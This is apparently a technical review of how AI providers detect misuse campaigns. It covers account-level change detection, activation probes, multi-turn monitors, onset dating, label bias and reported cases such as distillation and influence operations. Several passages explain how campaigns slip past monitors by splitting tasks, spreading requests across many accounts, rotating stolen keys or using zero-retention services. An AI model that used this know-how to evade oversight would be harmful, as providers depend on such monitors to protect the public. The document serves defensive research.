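| Ordinary account | 1,000 | 12 | 3.4 | 14 |
| Very large customer | 1 million | 10,002 | 99 | 0.5 |
| Whole stream | 10 million | 100,002 | 315 | 0.15 |

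In the whole stream, the campaign would have to send about 18,000 requests a day to stand out as clearly as 200 do in the ordinary account. Its actual share of the stream is 0.002%, and Liu and colleagues' detector missed about two-fifths of windows even with a 5% attack share. The calculation also omits drift, which would probably change the overall flag rate by much more than 48 in 10 million from one day to the next.

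If a customer resells access or runs a popular app, its account carries requests from many people, and a campaign can be almost as hard to detect there as in the whole stream. To tell those people apart, the provider would need the customer to pass on an identifier for each end user.

### The cost of 100,000 detectors

Suppose a provider uses CUSUM detectors and updates them once a day. With a threshold of 5.9, a single CUSUM on the whole stream has an average run length of at least e^5.9, or about 365 days. If the provider instead ran one for each of 100,000 accounts at the same threshold, it could have as many as 274 false alarms a day. To return to one a year across all the accounts, it would have to raise each threshold by ln(100,000) = 11.5, to 17.4.

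Watching accounts separately detects the campaign much sooner in this example, despite the higher threshold. With a flag rate of 5% instead of 1%, each of the account's requests supplies 0.0413 of evidence on average, so its 1,200 requests on the first day supply 49.6, far above the threshold of 17.4. The whole stream supplies only about 0.012 a day, so it would take around 500 days to reach the lower threshold. The extra 11.5 delays detection more when each account supplies little evidence a day. A campaign that supplied 1 a day would take 17 days to detect with the higher threshold, instead of 6 with the lower one.

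Halme and Koivunen describe a more general rule. The designer gives each possible set of affected streams a weight p, with the weights adding up to 1, and raises the threshold for that set by log(1/p). If every account has the same weight, 1/100,000, the threshold rises by 11.5.

A limit of one false alarm a year may be stricter than a provider needs. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. A company at that scale might accept one false alarm a day from a campaign detector, which would lower the threshold from 17.4 to 11.5.

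It could also limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Halme and Koivunen explain that this is fairly simple if the designer knows how likely a change is at each date. Guaranteeing the limit for every possible date is much harder. The known methods that do so raise their thresholds over time, so they can be very slow to detect late changes.

The best unit to monitor also depends on how widely a change spreads. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 streams and kept the total evidence constant while changing 1, 25, 50 or all 100. Methods designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when only one changed, but they lost this advantage as more streams changed. A provider could monitor both accounts and the whole stream, since a small change across thousands of accounts might not cross the threshold in any one account.

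### Cloned phones

*Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) is the most complete precedent for monitoring accounts. It describes a detector for mobile-phone cloning, in which a criminal copied a customer's identification numbers into another phone and made calls on the customer's bill.

Stolen API keys create a similar problem. In the three-week case that Anthropic described in September 2026, the attacker used another company's key to attack other organisations. The key's owner was presumably still sending its own requests, so the account would have contained both the owner's traffic and the attacker's.

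Fawcett and Provost first tried to classify single calls as fraudulent or legitimate, and found two problems. One was the lack of context, since a call from Brooklyn is normal for someone who lives there but strange for a customer in Boston. In their hypothetical example, half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and criminals use each cloned phone in the other city. Across all the calls, the place of origin would be unrelated to fraud, even though within each account it would separate fraudulent calls from legitimate ones.

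The other problem was that even one person's calls vary a great deal. Any classifier that caught fraud on a significant number of accounts also raised far too many false alarms. The two best classifiers needed 1,054 and 1,861 rules. Each covered only about 60% of the test calls and classified about 75% of those correctly.

Their own system therefore learned its rules within accounts. For each of 879 accounts with known fraud, a program looked for differences between the fraudulent calls and the same customer's legitimate ones. One rule was that a night-time call from the Bronx has an 89% chance of being fraudulent. Many rules described only one account, so the program favoured those it had found in many accounts. It reduced 3,630 rules, each applying to at least two accounts, to 99.

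Each rule then became two monitors of a customer's own habits. Each monitor measured how much of the customer's normal use matched the rule over 30 days, then scored each later day by how far it exceeded that level. Suppose a customer normally spends five minutes a night on calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A night with 15 minutes scores (15 − 5)/2 = 5, and a night with three minutes scores 0. The same 15 minutes might also score 0 for a customer who lived in the Bronx.

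Finally, the system learned how to combine the monitors, using days that Fawcett and Provost had labelled as fraudulent or not. It gave each monitor a weight, added up the weighted scores and raised an alarm if the total exceeded a threshold. The final detector used only 11 of the 198 monitors. More complicated neural networks fitted the training data better but did worse on the test data.

An AI provider could use the same design. A rule might match security-related requests made outside an account's usual hours. A security company that worked around the clock would normally have many such requests, so its monitor would not raise an alert. The same requests from an accounting firm's API key would produce a high score.

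### What the phone study found

The call records covered four months in the New York area. Fawcett and Provost used 879 accounts to learn rules and about 3,600 others for profiling, training and testing. They trained each detector on 10,000 account-days and tested it on 5,000 from other accounts, repeating this ten times with different accounts. They scored detectors by estimated cost, counting $5 for each false alarm and 40 cents for each minute of missed fraud.

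| Detector | Average cost |
|---|---|
| No alarms | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossibly fast journeys | $17,578 |
| The two single-call classifiers, with account profiles added | $8,611 and $8,686 |
| Best single monitor | $7,940 |
| Sudden rise in total use | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | $6,557 |
| Fawcett and Provost's system | $5,403 |
| Their system and the hand-built methods combined | $5,078 |

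Fawcett and Provost's system cost 18% less than the hand-built methods, which had taken several person-months to develop. Learning within accounts also clearly beat learning from all the calls together, even though they gave the single-call classifiers account profiles.

A simpler detector that checked only for sudden rises in total use achieved 88% of the full system's saving. A provider should probably try this before anything more elaborate, although it would tend to raise false alarms about the provider's best customers. Overlapping calls and impossible journeys were reliable signs of fraud, but many fraudulent days had neither.

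Fawcett and Provost also built their test so that 20% of the account-days were fraudulent, a much higher share than would occur in practice. Their system's best accuracy was 92%. A detector could reach that accuracy on this mix by flagging 80% of the fraudulent days and 5% of the others, and four out of five of its alarms would be correct. If only 0.1% of account-days were fraudulent, the same detector would raise about 62 false alarms for every correct one.

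Another test varied the share of days with fraud from 25% down to 1%. A detector that kept the threshold set for 20% cost more than one whose threshold was adjusted to each new share, and the gap widened as the share moved further from 20%. A provider that trains on a sample rich in campaigns would likewise have to reset the threshold for real traffic.

### Labels from phone bills

The labels came from customers who disputed their bills. The customer and a company representative settled on the dates of the fraud, and the company refunded the calls in that period. They rarely discussed individual calls, and if they disagreed about the dates, the representative usually accepted the longer period. An automatic check removed obviously legitimate calls, but it made mistakes.

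Fawcett and Provost therefore cleaned the data further. They discarded a refunded call if the customer had also called the same number outside the disputed period. They counted a day as fraudulent only if it included at least five minutes of fraudulent calls, and left out days with one to four minutes. They also waited two weeks before collecting the data, so that late reports could come in.

The most instructive error came from the refund process, which sometimes erased or replaced parts of a call's record. This left odd values, such as a cell site numbered 0, which showed that somebody had already refunded the call. The rule-learning program rated these values as excellent signs of fraud. Fawcett and Provost found five or six such values and removed the affected records.

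An AI provider could easily make the same mistake. If it keeps flagged text longer than other text, a classifier trained on old logs might learn to treat surviving text as a sign of misuse. A suspension might also leave error codes in the last hours of an account's traffic. Before training, the provider should check that every field has the value it would have had at the time of the request, before anyone investigated.

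A detector can also look better than it is when related account-days appear in both the training and test data. Fawcett and Provost kept training and test accounts separate because fraud within one cloning episode is more alike than fraud in different episodes. In their earlier work, some hand-built methods had used data that overlapped with the test data, and those methods performed slightly worse once this was corrected. For misuse campaigns, the equivalent is to keep all the accounts from one campaign together in either the training set or the test set.

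### Scoring every request

The phone records gave times, places and numbers, but not what anyone said. An AI provider may have the full text of each request, so a single request can reveal much more than the record of a single call could.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a request-level monitor for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model calculates internally while processing text). The probe updates its score after every token and carries information forward from earlier in the conversation. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the system's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

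The probe was trained on 1,041,072 labelled chunks of conversation, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. A language model answered a series of policy questions about each chunk and left it unlabelled if the answers did not settle whether it was harmful. The conversations came from real use, outside suppliers and an automated system that attacked the model. A provider is unlikely to have close to a million labelled campaigns, but it can produce labelled requests automatically.

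Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The two flagged similar shares of harmless conversations, 5.44% for the probe and 5.85% for the language model. The probe flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. Many of these chunks were in harmful conversations, and on inspection some appeared to be harmful chunks that the labelling model had missed.

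The labels had to match the unit of detection. When Alfano and colleagues trained similar probes with one label for a whole conversation, the probes became slightly better at recognising harmful conversations but much worse at finding the harmful part. Scores for locating harmful requests fell from about 0.90 to between 0.60 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A provider that labels whole accounts as malicious should therefore expect its detector to recognise malicious accounts better than malicious requests.

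False alarms varied widely with the type of traffic. At the same setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions in an outside dataset but 6.93% of harmless conversations from deployment data. At 100,000 harmless sessions a day, those rates would produce 560 and 6,930 false alarms. Long sessions also give any monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

Such a probe can stop a harmful reply while the model is still writing it, which no account-level detector can do. Its errors also matter less if the provider sums its scores for each account and compares the total with that account's usual level. A security company might then have 5% of its requests flagged every day without triggering an alarm.

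### Context without losing the moment

Some misuse is visible only across several requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using simulated conversations in which a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. A monitor that read only the assistant's latest message caught 78.4% of these conversations, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 95.6%. Both monitors were limited to flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

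However, the monitor with more context usually raised its alarm too early. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came between the assistant's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The monitor that read only the latest message raised a well-timed alarm in 33% of harmful conversations, and the one that read everything did so in 17%. A third monitor, which read everything but judged only the assistant's current action, caught 94.3% of harmful conversations and was well timed in 43%.

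The distinction mattered even more when the harmful instruction came from an outside source, such as an email the assistant read. The monitor that judged the whole conversation did barely better than chance, because the harmless examples also contained the malicious text, but the assistant ignored it. Judging the current action with the same context gave almost perfect results. A detector can therefore use a long history as context and make a separate decision about each request.

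Isak and Dressman's per-user list extends the history across sessions. Ten requests for the same part of a harmful task count once, whereas a sum of scores would count all ten.

### New accounts

Fawcett and Provost tested only accounts with at least 30 days of use before any fraud, because the monitors needed that time to learn each customer's habits. A criminal who opens an account for a campaign may misuse it from the first day. The account's behaviour then never changes, and a monitor would learn the misuse as normal.

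The provider could start each profile from the average new customer and gradually replace it with the account's own history. Suppose it treats the average as 1,000 past requests with a flag rate of 1%. If the account's real flag rate is 5%, its profile will show 3% after 1,000 requests and 4.6% after 9,000. The detector therefore has only a short time to identify unusual behaviour before the profile adapts to it. A slower-changing profile would allow more time, but it would also cause more false alarms for legitimate customers with unusual needs.

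Labelled campaigns are especially useful for new accounts, because a classifier trained on them can compare an account with past campaigns instead of with its own history. Stuetzle and colleagues' d_lik would work for this, but d_dif would stay near zero if the account had been harmful from the start.

The provider can also make the detector more sensitive to new accounts. Under Halme and Koivunen's rule, it could give half of the total weight to the newest 2,000 of its 100,000 accounts. The thresholds for those accounts would then increase by 8.3 instead of 11.5, while the thresholds for older accounts would increase by 12.2, only slightly more than before.

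### Campaigns across linked accounts

A campaign can also spread its requests so thinly that no single account stands out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns by AI companies that trained their own models on Claude's answers. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. In one case, a proxy service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the campaign's traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

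Many of the prompts looked harmless individually, but the pattern became clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

Suppose the 200 daily requests from the earlier example come from 40 accounts, each of which also sends 25 harmless requests. The evidence from each account then grows by only 1.24 a day and would take about 14 days to reach the threshold of 17.4. The combined evidence from all 40 accounts still grows by 49.6 a day.

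If the provider had already used payment details to sort the 100,000 accounts into 50,000 groups, the threshold for each group would be 5.9 + ln(50,000) = 16.7, and the campaign's group would cross it on the first day. Without such clues, the provider would have to consider every possible set of 40 accounts, which is so many that the threshold would rise by about 350 and detection would take about a week.

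This is still faster than waiting for a single account to cross its threshold, but the calculation assumes that harmless accounts behave independently. Their behaviour often changes together, for example when a popular app releases an update. A search through all possible groups would find many of these harmless changes. Shared payment details are more specific, though they can also connect unrelated users of one reseller or employees of one company.

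A detector can also score each account separately and then look for a change in the whole set of scores. Kor, Gaikwad and colleagues did this with simulated crowds in *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (2025). They trained a neural network to reproduce normal movement data and used its errors to measure how unusual each person's behaviour was. They then tracked the average, variance or overall distribution of these errors over time. The method needs no labelled events and allows people to join or leave the crowd, as accounts do on an API.

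The choice of summary statistic matters when only a few accounts are involved. Suppose 40 of 100,000 accounts each score five standard deviations above normal. If ordinary scores are independent and Gaussian, the average rises by only about 0.6 of its own standard deviation, which would be easy to miss. The variance rises by about 2.2 of its own standard deviations, because squaring gives large scores more influence. Several days of such readings would be much stronger evidence, but the alarm would not identify the accounts responsible.

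To train a detector on linked accounts, investigators have to record which accounts belonged to each campaign. Anthropic notes that when it bans one account in a proxy network, a new one takes its place. If investigators labelled every replacement as a separate incident, the training data could show thousands of starts for one campaign, nearly all of them later than the real one.

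## Dating and labelling the start of a misuse campaign

Before a detector can learn from a past campaign, an investigator has to decide when the campaign began. There are at least four dates to choose from:

- *Account creation*: the actor opens the account that later sends the harmful requests.
- *First preparatory request*: the actor first uses the model for the campaign, perhaps for something that looks harmless by itself.
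- *First clearly harmful request*: the actor sends something that a reviewer would judge to break the rules without knowing what came later.
- *Discovery*: the provider first identifies the campaign.

The first preparatory request best fits the definition of onset, because it is the campaign's first appearance in the logged traffic. It is also the hardest to find, since investigators can usually recognise it only in hindsight. A provider can easily look up the dates of account creation and discovery, but either may be months away from the onset.

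Some campaigns lack one of these dates. When an attacker uses stolen API keys, the account's creation date is when an innocent customer opened it. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who worked entirely on stolen keys for a month in spring 2026, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. In that case, the useful date is when the attacker first used each key.

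Other campaigns have no clearly harmful request. One Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on its dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and according to Anthropic the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

### Two campaigns and their dates

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers).

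One of the clearest timelines in Anthropic's report is that of a freelance team, probably based in Russia, that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the operation in mid-May 2026, roughly three to six months later. Anthropic does not give dates for the first clearly harmful request or the discovery. Since the report covers disruptions up to August, the discovery came at most three and a half months after the operation began.

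The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. If a provider labelled everything from all nine as harmful, a detector trained on those labels might mainly learn to recognise freelance programming.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case with dates much closer together. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused, and the user paused. At the end of October, the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI gives view counts for the campaign's videos as of 28 November, so it probably discovered the campaign within about six weeks of the first request.

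In this case the first preparatory request was also clearly harmful. But OpenAI's log then shows no activity from the campaign for about two weeks, while it continued elsewhere. If an investigator labelled the whole period as an event, the classifier would learn from two weeks without campaign requests as an example of a campaign.

Dates from outside the log can help, but they may mark something other than the start of misuse. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had registered them within ten weeks in mid-2025. On 11 September, the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Neither the registration dates nor the publication date shows when the agency first used Claude.

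OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban in August 2026 on accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that the institute's website dated from February 2025, but that OpenAI's models had not written its content. An onset label based on the website could therefore be more than a year early for this campaign.

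The table shows what is public about the main cases in this section. The last two come from OpenAI's February report and the others from Anthropic's September report.

| Case | Start | Duration | Accounts | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone software | Mid-May 2026 | Not disclosed, at most 3.5 months | Nine, eight with only ordinary work | Internal investigations |
| Fake news sites | First use of Claude not disclosed | Not disclosed | One | Investigations into influence operations in the region |
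| Hacktivist | Spring 2026 | One month | Stolen keys, number not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Dating apps | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, figures cover two weeks in April 2026 | Total not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 29 | Internal investigations |
| Political posts in Kenya | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | One | Tip from OpenAI |
| Russian procurement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | One | Not disclosed |
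| Platform for virologists | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, resumed after bans in May 2026 | Not disclosed | A blocked request |
| Distillation by Alibaba | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, figures cover May to July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups | Not disclosed |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Mid-October 2025 | At least two weeks | One | Not disclosed |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | One | Lead from Meta |

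Only the drone and Takaichi cases have a start date known to within a couple of weeks. The cases include misuse of chat and coding products as well as the API, but the dating problem is much the same for all three.

The companies' internal records must be more exact than this. Anthropic could tell, for example, that a weapons team in Yemen returned to Claude within hours of a rocket test that appears to have failed. A provider can also examine the account's earlier requests, its network addresses and other customers' traffic from the same weeks. Outside researchers have none of this data, so they can use the public cases to study how to date the start of a campaign, but not to train a detector.

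Even a complete log omits anything the actor did before first using the model. Anthropic found that the people behind a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic had done most of their planning offline before sending any prompts.

### How the date changes what a detector learns

Suppose the drone team created its main account on 1 January, started the operation on 15 May and sent its first clearly harmful request on 1 June. The provider discovered the campaign and banned the account on 15 July. These exact dates are invented, but the first two are consistent with Anthropic's description.

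The provider trains a classifier on daily summaries of this account's traffic. One pattern, perhaps long sessions of firmware testing, is 100 times as common on campaign days as on ordinary days. With correct labels and enough data, a day with this pattern would supply log 100 = 4.6 of evidence for a campaign. Another pattern is 100 times as common on ordinary days as on campaign days, so a day with it would supply −4.6.

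Mislabelled days weaken this evidence. Let r be the true ratio, 100 for the first pattern and 0.01 for the second. If a share a of the days labelled "campaign" are really ordinary, the classifier learns the ratio (1 − a)r + a. If a share c of the days labelled "ordinary" really belong to the campaign, it learns r/(1 − c + cr).

| Date used as the onset | Days labelled "campaign" | Wrong labels | Evidence from the campaign pattern | Evidence from the ordinary pattern |
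|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account creation | 195 | 134 ordinary days | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| First preparatory request | 61 | None | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| First clearly harmful request | 44 | 17 campaign days | 2.1 | −4.5 |
| Discovery | 0 | 61 campaign days | No examples to learn from | No examples to learn from |

If the labelled start date is too early, the learned ratio can't fall below a. This mainly weakens the evidence against a campaign, so ordinary days would hardly lower a CUSUM's total and false alarms would become more common. If the date is too late, the ratio can't exceed 1/c, which mainly weakens the evidence for a campaign and would delay detection.

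The calculation assumes that the campaign looks the same throughout. If its first 17 days looked different from the rest, the third option would be worse than it appears in the table, because every example of the early phase in the classifier's training data would be labelled as ordinary traffic.

The choice of onset date also affects how the provider scores an alarm. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 20 May and the tolerance window is seven days. If the onset is 15 May, the alarm counts as a detection after five days. If the onset is 1 June, it is a false alarm. If the onset is 1 January, the alarm is more than four months late and the campaign counts as missed.

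Leaving the uncertain days between 15 May and 1 June out of training would avoid wrong labels, but it would also remove the start of the campaign. It therefore seems better to record all four dates, with a range where the evidence is unclear, and to test whether the choice matters.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over the year to March 2026. The study has far more examples than the case reports, but its labels serve a different purpose, which is to classify each account's methods. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers chose those with enough detail to classify. This probably favours accounts that were active long enough to leave plenty of evidence.

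Anthropic summarised the activity it had observed for each account. The researchers extracted the methods in each summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques, with a median of 16 techniques per account. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

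These labels record what an account did but not when the misuse began. Guru and colleagues report no onset dates, though they found that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% to 56.1% between the two halves of the year. They also treat each account as a separate actor, so the operator of the Bangladeshi fake-news campaign, who rotated through 29 accounts, would count as 29 actors. Because Anthropic had banned every account in the study, a classifier would also need harmless accounts from elsewhere for comparison.

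The technique labels could still help with dating if a provider attached a time to each observation. In the study, 69% of accounts used Claude to develop capabilities such as malware, which is usually preparation. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the network. The first appearance of each technique would date preparation and live attack separately.

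However, a list of techniques can leave out what makes a campaign dangerous. The actor behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many. According to Guru and colleagues, the main difference was that this actor had built a system in which the AI carried out many stages of the attack by itself.

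The risk score would also make a poor training label. It draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a detector given the same classifiers' flags as input would partly learn to reproduce their output. The score can also be high when the user intends no harm, because Guru and colleagues designed it to register cases such as a novice accidentally creating an exploit that can spread by itself.

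### Late labels and deleted logs

A campaign can be labelled only after somebody discovers it, and sometimes the discovery depends on people outside the company. OpenAI began investigating the pro-Russian articles in Africa after a lead from Meta. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a group in Cambodia. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Outsiders can usually notice a campaign only once its results appear elsewhere, so these labels may arrive especially late.

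Until then, the provider's training data will include the campaign's traffic labelled as ordinary. In the drone example, a detector trained on 30 June would have 46 days of the campaign among its examples of ordinary traffic. The provider could leave out recent traffic until most campaigns from that period have been discovered. Fawcett and Provost waited two weeks for reports of phone fraud, but the provider in the drone example would have to wait two months.

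By 15 July, a provider that deletes text after 30 days would have no text from before 15 June, except requests it had kept because a classifier flagged them. It would have lost most of the text it was waiting to label from the first 31 days of a 61-day campaign. The earliest surviving request would probably be the earliest flagged one, so investigators would tend to date the campaign's start to the first clearly harmful request. Where its agreements allow, a provider could reduce this bias by keeping daily counts and classifier scores for longer than the text.

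Zero data retention can completely hide the start of a campaign. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that aimed to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The investigation led to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic offers no service. The platform had used a zero data retention service to conceal what its users asked. Anthropic could date the request it blocked, but the users' earlier requests would be much harder to recover.

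The platform's operator regained access within days of the bans, and its users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. If investigators labelled this activity a new campaign, its first requests would come from an actor who already knew how to avoid the safeguards. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require some data retention and checks on users and their institutions.

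Providers share some of what they find, mainly indicators such as web domains and network addresses. Anthropic does not describe sharing request logs. In the biology cases, it withheld the names of institutions, countries and agents from the public because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm.

One company's log may show only part of a campaign. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI reported that a previous offender had returned to its own service. The campaign could have started at a different time at each company, and an actor who seems new to one provider may have months of practice on another. Sharing the date of first use along with the indicators would help investigators find the earlier activity.

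### When investigators disagree about harm

Security testers and attackers often send the same requests. Trying to break into a server is legitimate if its owner has agreed, but the log may contain no evidence of this. Anthropic describes an attacker linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters who broke into and extorted companies, and who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of them for reporting security flaws. An investigator could be certain that this person was an attacker and still be unsure which of their requests to label as harmful.

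Anthropic directs riskier security work through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders keep using its models. Membership gives investigators a reason to label a member's security requests as harmless. But they can't assume that a tester outside the program is an attacker, because the tester may not have applied.

A later request can sometimes show whether earlier ones were part of a misuse campaign. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to request price quotes, find suppliers and draft tender documents, and Anthropic says that each request seemed mundane. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Investigators who read such a briefing can relabel the earlier requests. A detector would not have had the briefing when those requests arrived, so it should not use information from it to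 score them.

Providers sometimes ban accounts for reasons other than harm. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic banned their accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, and does not claim that they intended harm. If a provider treated every ban as an example of misuse, its classifier might learn to recognise people who disguise their location. The provider should record the reason for each ban separately from its assessment of harm.

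The people sending the requests may not know that they are contributing to a misuse campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian influence operation that hired researchers in Latin America, apparently without telling them who was behind it. If such researchers used a model for their work, their requests would look honest because the researchers would be acting in good faith.

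Giving disputed cases their own label would keep them out of the training data. They still belong in the test data, because security testers are likely to cause many of the difficult alarms. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 15 of 20 confirmed campaigns and 8 of 10 disputed ones. The hit rate is 75% without the disputed cases and 77% if they all count as campaigns. But if they were all harmless, the detector raised eight false alarms. The provider should report results with the disputed cases counted as campaigns and with them counted as harmless.

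### Campaigns that grow gradually

Some campaigns begin with a test. Anthropic found that one AI company had sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract its reasoning. The company then used the successful methods in a larger attack. Anthropic does not name the company or date either stage. A labeller could reasonably date the onset to the first test request or to the start of the larger attack.

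Larger campaigns may also build up over time. Alibaba's distillation campaign made more than 151 million requests between May and July 2026 and peaked at nearly 3 million a day. If that total covers three full months, the average was about 1.6 million a day. Anthropic does not say how quickly the traffic grew.

A campaign can also become more clearly harmful without sending more requests. Anthropic describes a China-based researcher who developed 12 versions of a program for suppressing air defences. Partway through, the program's default scenario changed to 12 targets in Taiwan. Investigators could easily date that change, but the earlier versions were already military software. Anthropic found the case through internal investigations and does not disclose its dates or the number of accounts.

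How many labels an uncertain onset affects depends on whether the detector observes days or individual requests. Suppose a campaign starts with 10 requests a day and doubles its daily volume every week, reaching about 200 a day after 30 days and 3,800 a day after 60. Moving the onset from day 0 to day 30 changes half of the campaign labels over those 60 days if each observation is a day, but only about 5% if each is a request, because most of the requests come later.

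The choice of definition also changes the measured delay. An alarm on day 35 is 35 days late by the first definition and five days late by the second. A provider could define the onset as the first day with at least 200 campaign requests. It should choose that number before seeing the detector's results, because choosing it afterwards could make almost any detector look fast.

For training, the provider may not need a single start date. It could label each day with the campaign's share of the account's traffic and train a model to predict that share. The label would then rise gradually with the campaign. But investigators would have to decide which requests belonged to the campaign, which is difficult early on, when the requests still look ordinary.

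## Undetected and future campaigns missing from the labels

However carefully investigators date past campaigns, they can label only the ones that somebody caught. If they never mistake harmless traffic for misuse, the chance that traffic with measurements x has a label is

P(labelled | x) = e(x) · P(misuse | x)

where e(x) is the chance that the provider catches misuse of that kind. A classifier trained to separate labelled traffic from everything else learns this product. Its scores therefore depend both on how likely the traffic is to be harmful and on how well earlier methods detected such harm.

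Suppose one pattern of requests occurs only in misuse campaigns, but the provider's old detector catches just 10% of them. The other 90% are in the training data as examples of benign traffic, so a new classifier would score the pattern 1 × 0.10 = 0.10. Suppose a second pattern comes from harmless customers 80% of the time, and the old detector catches 80% of the campaigns that show it. The classifier would score this pattern 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. It would rank the mostly harmless pattern above the harmful one because it has partly relearned what the old detector catches.

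*Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2022) describes the same problem for detectors that learn only what is normal, as when Liu and colleagues added attacks to their reference pool. Security labels from outside a company can have a similar bias. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) reports that public blocklists tend to contain widely known types of malicious data.

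### An apparent hit rate of 86%

Suppose 100 campaigns ran last year, 50 of them conspicuous and 50 quiet. The old detector caught 80% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the quiet ones, so the provider has 45 labelled campaigns. The provider then trains a new detector that finds 95% of conspicuous campaigns and 10% of quiet ones.

| Kind of campaign | All campaigns | New detector finds | Labelled campaigns | New detector finds |
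|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 47.5 | 40 | 38 |
| Quiet | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 52.5 (52.5%) | 45 | 38.5 (86%) |

The provider can see only the labelled campaigns, so it would report a hit rate of 86% when the true figure is 52.5%. The new detector would find about 14 of the 55 campaigns the provider had missed.

The labels cannot show that the new detector is better than the old one. A campaign has a label only if the old detector caught it, so the old detector's hit rate on labelled campaigns is 100%, although its true hit rate is 45%.

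These figures assume that, within each kind, the new detector's chance of finding a campaign does not depend on whether the old one caught it. That assumption is probably optimistic, since the new detector learned from the campaigns the old one caught and may use the same classifier flags. In the extreme case, it would find all 45 labelled campaigns and only seven or eight of the others. Its hit rate on the labelled campaigns would then be 100%, while its true rate would still be 52.5%.

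### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier on some known positive examples, here the caught campaigns, and a larger set of unlabelled examples that could be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) is the main survey. Its examples include medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. Unlabelled traffic could be harmless, or it could be misuse that the provider missed. To separate the two, PU methods need an assumption about e(x), the probability that a positive example x is labelled.

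Most of them assume that e(x) is a constant, c, which means the provider catches every kind of misuse equally often. The true probability of misuse is then the classifier's score divided by c, and the hit rate on the labels equals the true hit rate. A common way to estimate c is to average the classifier's scores over the labelled examples, a method that *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) attributes to Elkan and Noto.

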